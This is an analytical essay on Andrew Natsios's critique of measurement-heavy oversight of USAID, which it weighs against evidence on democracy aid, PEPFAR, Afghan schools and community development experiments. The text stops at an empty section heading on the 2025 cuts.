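# Andrew Natsios on "obsessive measurement disorder" and the counter-bureaucracy in US foreign aid

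## The essay, USAID and the counter-bureaucracy

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was the US government's lead foreign aid agency from 1961, when President Kennedy created it, until July 2025, when the Trump administration closed it. It paid for famine relief, vaccination, farm research, roads, schools and the training of foreign officials, mostly through contractors, charities and universities. Andrew Natsios ran it under President George W. Bush, from May 2001 to January 2006 according to his *Resume of Andrew S. Natsios* (2020). In July 2010, as a visiting fellow at the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, he published a long essay about USAID's problems, *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010). He argued that auditors, budget examiners and congressional committees had gained so much control over the agency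 that its staff favored work they could count and document over work that would help poor countries run themselves. He attributed this to "obsessive measurement disorder" (OMD), his name for the belief that counting everything in a program improves policy and management.

In an oral history, the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Andrew Natsios* (2019), Natsios described serving twelve years as a Republican in the Massachusetts legislature before joining USAID in 1989 to direct its disaster office. He was a vice president of World Vision, a Christian charity that carries out aid programs, from 1993 to 1998, and then Massachusetts's secretary of administration and finance. The New Republic, in a passage the institute reposted as *Losing Hearts and Minds* (2010), found his critique more persuasive because he had both handed out aid money and helped lead an organization that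 received a great deal of it. His career is also a reason for some caution, since aid agencies and their contractors gain from lighter oversight. Natsios relies mainly on cases he saw and conversations with colleagues, and he reports finding no earlier research on how compliance rules affect US aid.

### Three kinds of aid work

Natsios divides USAID's work into service delivery, institution building and policy reform. Service delivery means supplying things directly, such as food after a disaster, malaria bed nets, immunizations and school buildings. Institution building means training staff and setting up routines and business systems until a country's own ministries, firms and associations can work without outside help. Policy reform means long discussions with ministers, legislators, business people and local groups about changing laws and policies.

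Natsios distinguishes service delivery from institution building by who controls the result. A charity with USAID money can immunize a district's children by itself. If USAID funds, trains and equips the local health ministry to do the job, success depends on the ministry, takes longer and is harder to see. Natsios nonetheless regards building up the ministry as the purpose of the aid, because the aid will end and someone must then run the clinics. He would keep service delivery, which he calls essential where a state has collapsed, but wants it to support institution building wherever there is an institution to build. The two overlap in practice. After 2001, USAID helped pay for a chain of clinics in Afghanistan that treated patients and was also meant to become the country's public health system.

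### Who the overseers are

The word "counter-bureaucracy" comes from William Gormley, a Georgetown University professor. In a 1996 article, *Counter-bureaucracies in Theory and Practice*, he defined it as a lasting government agency whose main mission is "to monitor, criticize, and improve the performance of other government agencies". For USAID, Natsios counts these bodies among its members:

- the inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency from within and reports both to its head and to Congress, and the special inspectors general for Iraq and Afghanistan;
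- the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and supervises how agencies perform;
- the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates on behalf of Congress;
- the congressional committees that oversee aid;
- the State Department's Office of the Director of Foreign Assistance, known as "F", which dates from 2006.

Natsios also includes the rules these bodies enforce, chiefly the 1,977 pages of federal contracting regulations and the 450-page Foreign Assistance Act. This stretches Gormley's definition, since a statute is not an agency. It also makes the term broader, so an officer's complaint about a contracting rule counts as a criticism of the counter-bureaucracy just as a complaint about a performance indicator does.

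Within the counter-bureaucracy, OMB works for the president, GAO for Congress, and the inspector general for both, so none of them has to add up their combined demands on an aid officer. At one point, GAO, USAID's inspector general and the special inspector general for Iraq were all evaluating the same USAID work in Iraq.

Congress also controls aid through earmarks, which specify in the budget what the money must be spent on and involve no measurement. Austan Mogharabi, a former USAID officer who reviewed Natsios's new book for The Foreign Service Journal (2026), managed a budget of $120 million in Senegal in 2024. He could allocate $1 million of it at his discretion, and he describes even that as unusual. Some of what Natsios attributes to an obsession with measurement may therefore result from interest groups and legislators wanting the money spent on their own causes.

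### A production agency by decree

Natsios drew his theory from James Q. Wilson, the political scientist who had taught him at Harvard in 1980. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* (1989) sorts government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| | Managers can observe the results | Managers cannot observe the results |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can observe the work | Production agency (Social Security Administration) | Procedural agency (Occupational Safety and Health Administration) |
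| Managers cannot observe the work | Craft agency (Army Corps of Engineers) | Coping agency (police departments, the State Department) |

The Social Security Administration performs the same tasks in hundreds of offices across a rich and stable country, and a manager can check both how a claim is processed and the payment that follows. Managers can't observe a diplomat's conversations, and nobody can say with confidence what those conversations achieved.

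Natsios argues that USAID was always a mixture of craft and coping agency. Its disaster relief, health and family planning programs were craft work. Headquarters could not watch a relief team in the field, but it could follow death, infection and birth rates. Relief officials treat more than one death per 10,000 people per day as a crisis. Programs to reform courts or advise on a constitution fit the description of coping. From the 1990s on, reformers in Washington tried to manage the whole agency as a production agency, with common indicators and yearly reviews.

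The argument is much stronger for the agency's coping work than for its craft work. Managers can observe the results of craft work, so it makes sense to judge those programs by results and to set targets for things like malaria infections. Craft work was also a large part of what the agency did. At a meeting that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *A Year Without USAID and What Comes Next*, Natsios said health and humanitarian programs made up about 55 percent of the aid budget before the closure. He would reply that the budget shifted toward these programs because they are easy to measure.

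### How oversight grew

Natsios begins the history with Robert McNamara, who went from the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to the Defense Department. There, in the 1960s, he introduced the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System, a RAND Corporation method that shifted attention from what a program consumed to what it produced. His staff judged weapons and operations in Vietnam by kill ratios, which looked good even as the war went badly. President Johnson nevertheless ordered the rest of the executive branch to adopt the system, and later presidents added their own schemes.

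In 1969 USAID devised the "logical framework", which requires every project document to set out activities, outputs, purposes and goals. Within a few years, 35 other Western government aid agencies had copied it. Natsios cites this to show that today's critics are reinventing an old tool. It also shows that some of the demand for indicators came from inside the profession he is defending.

Financial suspicion came from Herbert Beckington, a retired Marine Corps general who was USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994. He told the Washington Post that the agency's white-collar crime rate was higher than that of downtown Detroit, and his deputy opened a training session for new officers by telling them "we know you are all crooks". Beckington's audits listed missed deadlines, slow implementation and unfinished projects. Natsios considers these mostly signs of development work going as it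 should, because a project that local people help to design and manage will run late. Newspapers then printed photographs of investigators leading two senior officers away in handcuffs, which Natsios thinks did more than any other event to turn the staff toward compliance. By 1992 Senator John Glenn, whose committee oversaw government operations, was writing to Beckington that something was "fundamentally wrong" between the inspector general's office and the agency.

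Indicators became widespread with the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which required each federal agency to write a strategic plan, a performance plan with measures, and a report on its results. Agencies had several years to prepare, but USAID's administrator, Brian Atwood, started immediately. The Secretary of State and Senator Jesse Helms wanted to fold USAID into the State Department, and Atwood hoped to prove the agency's worth with numbers. A former OMB official told Natsios that USAID had taken "a double or triple dose" and applied numerical indicators where they made no sense. Atwood remained proud of the system but conceded that it went too far. He recalled that the inspector general's office wanted goals measured every six months for work that needed five to ten years. The old procedures had needed fixing, though. It could take 27 months to get from a new idea to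 an expert in the field, and staff had more than 46 manuals to follow.

The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, ranked USAID first among 24 federal agencies for the quality of its reporting for 1999. Critics still accused the agency of having no results to show. Natsios takes this as evidence that compliance never satisfies the overseers, and he has a point. But Mercatus was scoring reports, and an agency can write an excellent report on a poor program, or on a good one whose benefits have not yet appeared.

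The agency was shrinking in the same years, from 4,058 permanent American employees in 1980 to 2,200 in 2001. By then, only six engineers remained. Natsios blames the layoffs of the 1990s on the Clinton administration's drive to "reinvent government", which included the 1993 law. Many inside USAID instead attributed the layoffs to cost overruns on a botched financial computer system. Natsios considers and rejects that explanation in a footnote.

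Under George W. Bush, OMB introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which scored hundreds of federal programs and was supposed to tie their budgets to the scores. The F office followed in 2006. Natsios had proposed a unit of 20 to 30 people, led by USAID's administrator, to coordinate aid budgets with the State Department. Instead, under Randall Tobias, a former chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, the office developed a system of 400 standard indicators, which had grown to 1,100 by the time of the essay. Natsios credits the office with a database that immediately showed what USAID was spending on a program, and wishes he had had it.

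### What the auditors are for

According to Natsios, the inspector general and GAO also justify their budgets each year with numbers, namely the dollars that their audits and investigations have supposedly saved. Career officers told him that this rewards auditors for exaggerating waste. Those officers were themselves being audited, and Natsios cites no findings that were rechecked and found inflated, so the charge rests on their word and the plausibility of the incentive. Political pressure adds to the incentive, since no elected official wants to look soft on waste. Aid officers get in trouble for breaking a reporting rule, but not for failing to discuss reform with a local minister. Natsios blames the structure, which presidents and committees kept adding to, usually after an audit had exposed a weakness, and does not accuse the auditors of bad faith.

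Those weaknesses were often real. Congress created the modern inspectors general in 1978, a few years after Watergate, amid wide distrust of government and worry about fraud in large benefit programs. Aid carries its own dangers because it moves a great deal of money through countries with weak courts and bookkeeping. Natsios grants that Beckington was right about those dangers. Speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, he himself cited an audit in Kenya that found clinic workers selling HIV drugs and keeping the money, and another in Ethiopia that found officials charging poor people for free aid.

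Natsios answers the objection by distinguishing between the inspector general's tasks. He writes that financial audits, criminal investigations and reviews of weak business systems are essential and deserve protection. He opposes program audits, in which auditors judge whether a program is achieving its aims, and would give that task to evaluators trained in development.

This line is reasonable, but some cases don't fall clearly on either side of it. Suppose a school project is two years late. The delay may mean that villagers and the education ministry were arguing over the site, as Natsios would hope, or that the contractor was incompetent, or that someone was stealing. An auditor may not be able to tell which from the accounts alone, and asking what the money achieved would be the start of a program audit.

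### The closure and the book

The Trump administration halted and then dismantled USAID in the first half of 2025. NPR's *Farewell to USAID* (2025) reported that by the formal closure on 1 July, the administration had ended 83 percent of the agency's programs and laid off 94 percent of its staff of about 13,000, and that 718 people were to move to the State Department. Natsios called the closure "an abomination". The State Department justified it by saying that USAID had strayed from its mission and that much of its spending did not serve the national interest, which is a different complaint from a lack of measurable results.

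In a November 2026 podcast, Devex's *Why Republicans turned on USAID*, Natsios attributed the agency's closure to a nationalist backlash of the kind that has followed earlier crises in American history, rather than to its auditors. But he did argue that the counter-bureaucracy had paralyzed USAID long before, by demanding quick statistical proof of success while criticizing it for not handing programs over to local governments. For *What Would We Have Done Differently?*, Weisenfeld (2026) surveyed others who knew the agency well and found that they thought it capable of important results but saw "a compelling need for reform".

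Mark Dybul, who once led the US government's global HIV/AIDS program, put more of the blame on donors. He told the Council on Foreign Relations meeting that they had burdened poor countries with parallel systems and, by working through international organizations, had taken management capacity away from governments. Natsios answered that Dybul was describing about a dozen functioning states, and that USAID often worked in countries with no functioning ministries.

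The 2010 essay was meant to form three chapters of a book, which took another sixteen years. Natsios's *Guns Are Not Enough*, from Bloomsbury Academic, devotes one part to the counter-bureaucracy and also covers aid's clashes with diplomacy, defense and domestic politics. One bookseller gives its publication date as 11 December 2026, and another listing gives 21 January 2027. The term "obsessive measurement disorder" dates from the essay, and a Devpolicy blog post, *USAID* (2010), discussed it in November 2010, although Mogharabi's review in The Foreign Service Journal credits the book with coining it.

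## Obsessive measurement disorder and how it displaces work

Obsessive measurement disorder, which Natsios calls "an intellectual dysfunction", is a belief in counting everything. He supports some measurement, such as counting malaria infections, and wants Congress to pay for new indicators in fields that could use them. Measuring outcomes also differs from paperwork. The Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR. What About Everything Else?* (2026) argues that outcome data exposes waste and corruption far better than audits that follow receipts.

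Natsios lists the disorder as one of four reasons compliance work outgrew program work at USAID, any of which could overload an officer with paperwork. The others are a shrinking career staff, the growth of the oversight bodies, and congressional committees' growing demands for reports.

The essay describes three kinds of harm, often without distinguishing them. Reporting takes time that staff would otherwise spend on programs. Money and promotions go to work that produces numbers. And once officials are judged by a number, it can improve while what it is meant to measure gets worse. Each harm can occur without the others. A mission could spend too much time reporting on well-chosen programs, and a single figure that takes five minutes to report can distort a whole program. The remedies also differ, since hiring more staff would free up officers' time but would not make a misleading figure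 more accurate.

### Staff time

Ken Schofield, a former USAID mission director in the Philippines and acting head of the agency's policy bureau, described the field officer's year to Natsios in a March 2010 email.

| Months | What dominated the work |
|---|---|
| October and November | Reviewing and reporting on past performance |
| December to April | Writing the budget justification for the coming year, strategic plans for later years and operational plans for the current one |
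| August and September | Preparing and signing contracts and grants |

Schofield estimated that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every fiscal year and left "precious little time" to design new programs or monitor existing ones. He described which tasks dominated each month but did not count hours. Only the work of October and November consisted of measuring results. Any agency that spends public money has to write budgets, and USAID could not start a program without signing a contract or grant.

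Natsios says that OMB's program ratings and the State Department's annual operating plan each took about two months of work a year, on top of older budget duties. Schofield estimated from a study of personnel specialties that USAID had hired at least a third of its career officers specifically for compliance work.

Nena Vreeland, another USAID officer, was assigned to the agency's Africa Bureau in 1988 and 1989, where she asked colleagues just back from the field how they had spent a typical week. She asked about legislative requirements, financial accountability, and problems such as contractor disputes and equipment held up in customs. She also asked about substantive work with local counterparts, such as site visits, evaluations and ways around political obstacles. In a 1998 interview, she recalled that the routine requirements took up "almost 100 percent of people's time".

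Vreeland's colleagues described the agency several years before the results law of 1993, so that law's indicators cannot be the whole cause. Her category of routine work was also broad. It included tedious tasks that help run the program, such as getting equipment released from customs. If routine work already filled nearly the whole week in 1989, the indicator systems of the 1990s could have taken almost no time away from programs. Either her colleagues exaggerated or the new reports largely replaced older paperwork.

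Understaffing probably explains part of the problem. Aid spending more than doubled after September 2001, but the number of career staff began to recover only in 2005, and then slowly, so each officer had more money to account for even where the rules stayed the same.

USAID's own evaluations offer some evidence that programs suffered. Its evaluation office generally praised the design of programs and criticized how the agency carried them out. Natsios argues that reporting displaces the work of implementation. But programs in poor countries often go wrong in practice for reasons unrelated to reports to Washington.

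### Money and careers

Natsios uses Wilson's argument that work with measurable outcomes tends to drive out work without them to explain how budgets shift. His most striking example is USAID's scholarships for officials and members of civic groups from poor countries, which the agency's officers told him were its most successful kind of program. He writes that USAID granted 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s but fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010, because overseers demanded quicker results than scholarships can produce.

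Natsios does not specify whether the figure for the 1980s covers one year or the whole decade. If it is annual, the program shrank by about 95 percent. If it covers the decade, USAID had been granting about 1,750 scholarships a year, and the program shrank by somewhat more than 40 percent. USAID also closed 26 field missions and lost much of its staff in the 1990s, so scholarships might have declined under any system of measurement.

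Natsios suspects that health programs grew mainly because their results are easy to measure, though he allows for other reasons. Their share of the foreign aid budget, including the State Department's programs, rose from about 6 percent in fiscal year 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. (The 2008 figure comes from a report published in 2007, so it is probably a request or an estimate.) Programs for the rule of law and good governance received 8 percent in 2009, and only 4 percent outside Iraq and Afghanistan.

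Several of those reasons are strong. In 2003 President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS, which would have raised health's share regardless of how anyone measured the results. Politics also favored health. Natsios observes that no interest group lobbies for disease, whereas environmental groups oppose pesticides and genetically modified seed in farm aid, and American farm lobbies oppose agricultural programs abroad. Governance programs threaten powerful people in recipient countries.

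Spending on other programs can grow even as health takes a larger share of aid. Natsios puts the growth of foreign aid under Bush at 150 percent. As a rough illustration, if aid grew that much between 1995 and 2008, every $100 in 1995 would have become $250 by 2008. The part spent outside health would have risen from $94 to $175, or about 86 percent before adjusting for inflation, though much of the new money went to Iraq and Afghanistan.

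Natsios writes that health became the favorite sector of most aid agencies in Canada and Europe too, and that no European agency faces as much regulation as USAID. If both are true, heavy American oversight can't be the main reason for health's rise. He could reply that those agencies were under pressure from the Millennium Development Goals, the targets that governments adopted at the United Nations in 2000, which mostly measured services. His claim about measurability would then still stand, but auditors would be a smaller part of the explanation.

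Earmarks are probably the most serious rival explanation, because they determined how USAID divided its money before any field officer could choose. Mogharabi's tiny discretionary share in Senegal suggests how little was left. In Statecraft's *how to fix foreign aid*, Dean Karlan, USAID's former chief economist, recalled that Congress dictated how much to spend on each sector and in which countries, while missions decided what to fund within those limits. The Center for Global Development notes that attempts to narrow the agency's work drew criticism from people whose favored places and issues stood to lose.

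Measurement may also influence earmarks. Members of Congress may set money aside for health partly because they can tell voters how many children a program saved. Measurability would then still shape the budget, but through politicians rather than auditors. Natsios proposes exempting scholarships, institution building and similar programs from short-term indicators. That would protect them from some bad reviews, but it would not free money that Congress had already assigned elsewhere.

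Missions had more choice below the level of sectors, and the effect of measurement on careers is easier to believe there. Natsios writes that a bad audit or a failed program could end a Foreign Service officer's career, even if the officer had designed the program well. Officers therefore had good reason to avoid experiments and unfamiliar partners. Before the 1990s, programs typically ran for ten years, with a review after five, but their time horizon later shrank to one year.

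Natsios also complains that lawyers, accountants and procurement officers were being promoted to run missions. When he asked a senior officer why so many lawyers had been promoted, the officer said lawyers knew best how far they could put good development practice ahead of the rules without getting into legal trouble. Some of these promotions may have protected the work that Natsios wanted to save.

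For a survey published in October 2026, Weisenfeld and two colleagues questioned more than 50 USAID staff, most of whom had spent at least two decades at the agency (Duke Today, *Finding Important Voices on USAID*, 2026). Respondents thought that more strategic focus would have helped the agency most and saw its inability to say no as its greatest weakness. More than a quarter warned against aggressive cuts in oversight and preferred a simpler, more flexible system that focused on results and allowed for changing local conditions.

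These answers support Natsios's complaint about rigid rules, but the respondents, unlike Natsios, don't treat oversight as the agency's main problem. The sample is small. Long-serving staff also have their own loyalties, but these would presumably incline them to blame the auditors, so their support for oversight is stronger evidence.

### The burn rate

Natsios considers OMB's use of a program's burn rate, the amount of money it spends each month, perhaps the most destructive of the office's practices. Managers do have an obvious reason to follow the burn rate, since unspent money can mean that a project has stalled.

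On the first Tuesday of each month, from the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq until at least 2010, OMB and National Security Council staff asked the Pentagon, USAID and the State Department how fast their programs were paying out money. A slow program looked badly managed, so officers had reason to choose whatever arrangement would spend money soonest. When Afghans or Iraqis helped design and manage a program, it spent very little during months of debate and negotiation. Large contractors and charities could avoid that delay and hire staff within weeks, so an officer who wanted a good figure for the next meeting would give them the work. The money then went out on schedule, but local officials had little say in the program and were less prepared to run it after the aid ended.

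Senior aid officers protested at the meetings that the figure rewarded the wrong choices. Natsios also accuses some Obama administration officials of demanding faster spending and better audits while insisting that all the money go through local institutions.

The burn rate alone doesn't explain why Washington favored contractors. It also included payments to foreign governments, so the quickest way to raise it would have been budget support, in which a donor pays aid straight into a country's treasury. The United States gave only $391 million this way in 2007, less than 2 percent of its development aid. Natsios attributes the decline of budget support largely to Beckington and Congress, who believed nobody could audit the money properly. Large contractors suited Washington because they could spend quickly and document what they spent. They also saved officers effort, since a $1 million grant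 to a small charity took as much administrative work as a $20 million contract.

According to a footnote in the essay, USAID's Senegal mission compared several aid agencies in 2005 and found that those which left more decisions to their field offices paid out money faster on average. Natsios concludes that pressure from Washington pushes the agency toward centralized programs, which slow the spending that Washington wants to speed up. The finding shows that a demand for speed need not favor central control, but it is compatible with his point about local ownership, because an agency's field office can decide quickly while a local ministry takes much longer. He gives no figures comparing programs under monthly review with others, so the size of the effect is unknown.

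### Scoring sustainability

Daniel Morris's *Was USAID Really Neo-Colonial?* (2026) describes a measure that went wrong in much the same way. Morris was a USAID officer for 14 years, until the agency laid him off in July 2025. When officers graded funding proposals from local organizations, they usually gave credit for past performance with donor money. They also graded some proposals on sustainability, which should mean that an organization could survive without aid. In practice, an applicant could meet the requirement by showing that the grant would help it attract more donor money later. Officers had the same incentive, and Morris boasted in his own annual evaluations when an organization he managed "graduated" to more donor funding.

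Organizations sensibly adapted by hiring consultants who knew USAID's jargon, learning its monitoring software and spending many hours at embassy events. Morris thinks much of this served legitimate purposes, and that simple requirements such as attendance sheets helped groups keep better records. But this work took time and money away from finding other supporters. An organization could thus improve its sustainability score by becoming more dependent on donors, and many had little to fall back on when the money stopped in 2025.

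During the first Trump administration, USAID staff also filled in elaborate scorecards of countries' progress toward "self-reliance". Morris recalls no consistent definition of when a country would reach it, and he knows of no country that did before the initiative lapsed. This is one officer's recollection, but it supports Natsios's argument from the perspective of grant recipients.

### Counting Afghan schools

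In Afghanistan the Defense Department wanted to judge the education program by the number of school buildings completed. USAID officers argued in National Security Council meetings for measuring how many children were in school, what proportion were girls, how many textbooks were in classrooms, and how many trained teachers were being paid and showing up for work.

The military and USAID also built schools differently. The military quickly built schools when Afghan tribal chiefs allied with the United States asked for them. USAID consulted community groups, got the education ministry's approval for each site and required its main contractor, Louis Berger, to use Afghan construction firms. USAID fell behind schedule, and the Washington Post published a critical investigation in 2005. Natsios reports that the ministry often failed to staff the schools the military had built, and that people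 used the buildings for other purposes, which angered local residents. His source is a USAID officer who had worked with the military for two years but was not a neutral party to the dispute.

Natsios concedes that USAID's preferred counts also could not show whether the children were learning or whether the ministry could keep the schools going after the aid ended, which were the program's ultimate aims. They were still closer to those aims than a count of buildings, which could include schools with no pupils or teachers.

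The dispute also does not show that USAID managed its construction well. Natsios attributes the high cost of its schools to earthquake resistance, access for disabled people and additional classrooms, but he does not answer the charge that Louis Berger supervised the Afghan builders poorly. The Pentagon also had a different purpose, since a school could be a favor to an ally. Natsios proposes judging aid in war zones by its political effects, such as whether it wins over a local faction. By that standard, a fast building program might have been reasonable, although empty schools that angered the neighbors would have failed politically too.

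### Later uses of the term

Other writers have since given "obsessive measurement disorder" a broader meaning. Tiina Pasanen (2019), in *Are we suffering from obsessive measurement disorder?*, applied it to the whole international aid profession, including evaluators like herself at the British research institute ODI. She compared measurement to washing one's hands, which is healthy until it takes over one's life, and called it obsessive when it displaces implementation. Unlike Natsios's definition, hers depends on the effects of measuring rather than a belief in it, so an agency could meet it simply because its donors insisted on indicators.

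Pasanen was especially concerned about data that nobody uses. She described project plans that listed more and more indicators, and evaluations with more than 25 "key" questions, and doubted that the answers affected many decisions. Collecting unused data wastes time, but it does not distort a program as the burn rate did, because nobody acts on the data. She proposed dropping indicators that are merely nice to have and keeping those that help staff improve programs, along with a few that donors need.

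Natsios's former evaluation office collected data that did affect a decision. It asked hundreds of Asian farmers whether the agricultural advisers USAID had paid for were any help. Most said no, and USAID ended the program. Tobias abolished the office while introducing the system of standard indicators.

In The Foreign Service Journal, Mogharabi gives the term a third meaning, the tendency to value what can be counted over what matters. This is a bias in choosing programs, and an agency could have it even if it collected very little data.

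## Whether the most transformational aid is the least measurable

Natsios calls it a central principle of development theory that "those programs that are most transformational are the least measurable". By transformational, he means that a program lastingly changes a country's institutions or policies. If he is right, a preference for countable work does harm, because the most precisely measured programs are the least transformational.

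Natsios believes that the rule of law and good government matter more to development than anything else, and therefore that aid that improves institutions does the most good in the long run. The results of such aid are hard to predict, because local leaders may refuse it or change their minds. They also come late, because nobody can tell whether a ministry can work without outside help until that help has ended. Annual indicators will therefore show little, even when a program is going well.

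This reasoning supports only the narrower conclusion that short-term indicators may miss institutional change that evaluators could still measure ten years later. The principle also depends partly on how transformation is defined. If only a change in institutions counts, a vaccination campaign can't be transformational however many children it saves. Natsios does not attempt a proper test, which would rate many programs separately for how measurable they were and how much change they produced.

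### The Afghan constitution

Natsios's main example is the pair of national conventions, or Loya Jirgas, that led to Afghanistan's constitution of 2004. USAID paid the Asia Foundation, an American nonprofit, to organize them, and the foundation hired 62 foreign staff. It also recruited two constitutional scholars, one from Australia and one from Kenya, so that the constitution would not look like an American invention. The scholars explained to the convention's leaders how other countries had handled legal questions. Natsios asks how anyone could quantify the results, and compares the conventions to the one in Philadelphia in 1787, whose importance took many years to become clear.

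Parts of the result are easy to observe. The Afghans adopted a constitution, and it remained in force until the Taliban returned to power in 2021. It is much harder to tell how much the foreign staff and scholars contributed, since the Afghans might have written a similar document without them. Waiting longer would not show what the Afghans would have written on their own.

Two of Natsios's other examples were more measurable than he suggests. When USAID planned its Afghan clinics in late 2001, its health staff told him that results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate of children under five had fallen by 26 percent since the end of Taliban rule. That figure does not show whether the health ministry could run the clinics alone, but it is a result from an institution-building program that came on schedule. USAID also provided more than 90 percent of the budget of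 the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto's research center from 1982 to 2002. Natsios asks how anyone could measure the impact of research, but he also mentions that field evaluations did not find all the effects de Soto had predicted.

### Democracy aid across countries

The best statistical evidence in the essay concerns democracy programs, which Natsios considers especially hard to measure. USAID commissioned a study of their effects while he was running the agency. Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance & Democracy Building*, analyzed the years 1990 to 2003. Their model gave each country its own starting level of democracy and its own trend, and then tested whether democracy aid moved the country away from that trend. In simplified form:

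democracy score = starting level + (trend × years) + (*b* × democracy aid) + other influences

They measured democracy mainly with a 13-point index from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties. The estimate of *b* was 0.026 for each million dollars, so an extra $10 million in a year was associated with a gain of about a quarter of a point. That is large compared with the average country's gain of 0.04 points a year, but $10 million is also more than four times the $2.3 million in democracy aid that the average country received each year. For that average amount, the estimate implies a gain of about 0.06 points.

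Natsios concludes from this research that the results of democracy programs often appear after the money has stopped, so measuring them earlier may not be very useful. But the quarter-point gain appeared in the same year as the aid, and the researchers found a further gain the year after, so the delay was short. The study does support a different part of his argument, because the effect emerged only from comparing many countries over many years. A mission director could not have used that comparison to evaluate a single program to train judges.

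Later estimates were less encouraging. When Finkel, Perez and colleagues (2008) added data for 2004, the effect weakened because Iraq received about 31 percent of all American democracy aid that year without a matching improvement. Once they controlled for Iraq, the effect of $10 million was 0.29 points. In *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building*, Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2018) used a different, 0-to-100 index and estimated that $10 million had raised a country's score by about 7 points in 1992–2000 but by only 0.3 points in 2001–2014.

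A change in the source of the spending data may explain some of that drop. Relative to its scale, the estimate for the 1990s is also more than three times as large as the original one, so the exact numbers depend heavily on the index and the model. Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2020) found the decline again in an update, *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014*. They found that aid still helped in favorable conditions, such as in countries partway between autocracy and democracy, and where the United States gave little security aid. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *Democracy Aid*, similarly describe the wider research as generally positive, with many mixed or conditional results.

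Natsios used the 2007 findings to argue that governance programs deserved more money. By the time he wrote, an extra dollar was probably achieving much less than it had in the 1990s, which nobody could have discovered without measuring.

### Village institutions in Sierra Leone

Experiments can deal with the problem of attribution, at least on a small scale. In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) evaluated a community-driven development program in Sierra Leone. Such programs give communities money and help residents choose and manage their own projects, partly to make local decisions more inclusive. The participating communities were chosen at random, so the researchers could compare them with similar communities that did not take part.

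The program improved local public goods and economic conditions in the short run. It had no sustained effect on collective action, community decision-making, or the participation of women and other marginalized groups. The researchers had committed in advance to a plan for analyzing the data. They showed that without it, they could have picked out results to support either a favorable or an unfavorable account of the program's effect on institutions, and both would have been wrong. Exempting institution building from numerical targets would not remove the risk of selective reporting, since an evaluator who relies on interviews can also choose which answers to emphasize.

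In *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023) found large, persistent gains in public goods and market activity, and modest positive effects on institutions, eleven years after the program began. Natsios is right, then, that institutions can be slow to change, but the tangible benefits also lasted, and they were larger. An earlier version, *Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021), also compared the results with experts' forecasts. Local policymakers had been too optimistic, which is a reason not to rely only on the judgment of people close to a program. Still, researchers can't assign constitutions or finance ministries to countries at random, so they can't use this method to study the institutions that interest Natsios most.

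### The Green Revolution

Natsios lists agriculture among the sectors that matter most for transforming a country, and agriculture's greatest success, the Green Revolution, was easy to count. From the 1960s, farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Natsios cites an obituary of Norman Borlaug, the revolution's architect, that credited him with saving 300 million lives. He calls the figure "a public metric that works", but adds that it became available only four decades after Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970.

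The lives saved by the Green Revolution added up over decades, but farmers and officials could measure yields at every harvest. By 1970 the Nobel committee evidently had enough evidence to award Norman Borlaug the Peace Prize. Natsios could answer that the new seeds also needed research institutes, irrigation and sound farm policies, all of which took years to develop. Yet USAID's own attempt to build an institution around the Green Revolution in Asia was the network of agricultural advisers, which it closed after farmers said it was no help.

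### PEPFAR and the malaria program

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which began in 2003, is a harder test because it had both exact numerical targets and enormous effects. President Bush wanted it to prevent 7 million infections, treat at least 2 million people and care for millions of patients and orphans. The law required 55 percent of the money to go to treatment, and at least three-quarters of that to antiretroviral drugs, which patients must take for life to control HIV. Another 20 percent was for prevention and 15 percent for palliative care.

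Randall Tobias, who ran PEPFAR before he led the F office, gave the AIDS program much the same design in every country. Contractors and charities did much of the work and largely bypassed health ministries, which had little capacity and chronic problems accounting for money. Where clinics were scarce, some of these organizations put up tents and began treating patients almost as soon as the money arrived.

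Tobias's system counted each person who went to a clinic for the drugs. Many never came back, so the count exaggerated how many people were on treatment. This was a flaw in the indicator, and a count of patients still on treatment a year later would have been much closer to what mattered. Natsios explains the flaw clearly, but near the end of the essay he cites two and a half million people reportedly on the drugs as lives saved.

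His more serious charge is that PEPFAR spent little on building institutions in its first five years. South Africa was the exception, because its government would not let the United States pay for the drugs and told it to concentrate on training and capacity. PEPFAR later claimed to have spent 32 percent of its budget on training. Natsios calls this misleading, since the program had hired many of the trainees away from existing hospitals and clinics and may have weakened them. He concludes that PEPFAR was really a very successful disaster relief program, except that HIV patients need their drugs indefinitely, while disaster relief ends when people recover.

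When Bush announced a $1.2 billion malaria program in 2005, Natsios told the White House that he would run it on Tobias's model if USAID could control it. He signed a memo setting aside the agency's traditional practice and now describes this as "capitulating to the counter-bureaucracy". The program reduced infections, as it was supposed to, but he considers it no more sustainable than PEPFAR. Because his admission is unflattering to him, it is strong evidence about the incentives he faced, but it is weaker evidence that the centralized model was a mistake.

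Epidemiologists who compared 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 found that high USAID spending per person was associated with a 65 percent reduction in deaths from HIV/AIDS and a 51 percent reduction in deaths from malaria. As a check, they looked at deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, and found no significant link. They could not rule out other causes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. AIDS was killing teachers, nurses and civil servants, and keeping them alive helped preserve the institutions that Natsios wanted aid to build. A definition of transformational aid that leaves out these effects is a poor guide to spending an aid budget.

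### The 2025 cuts

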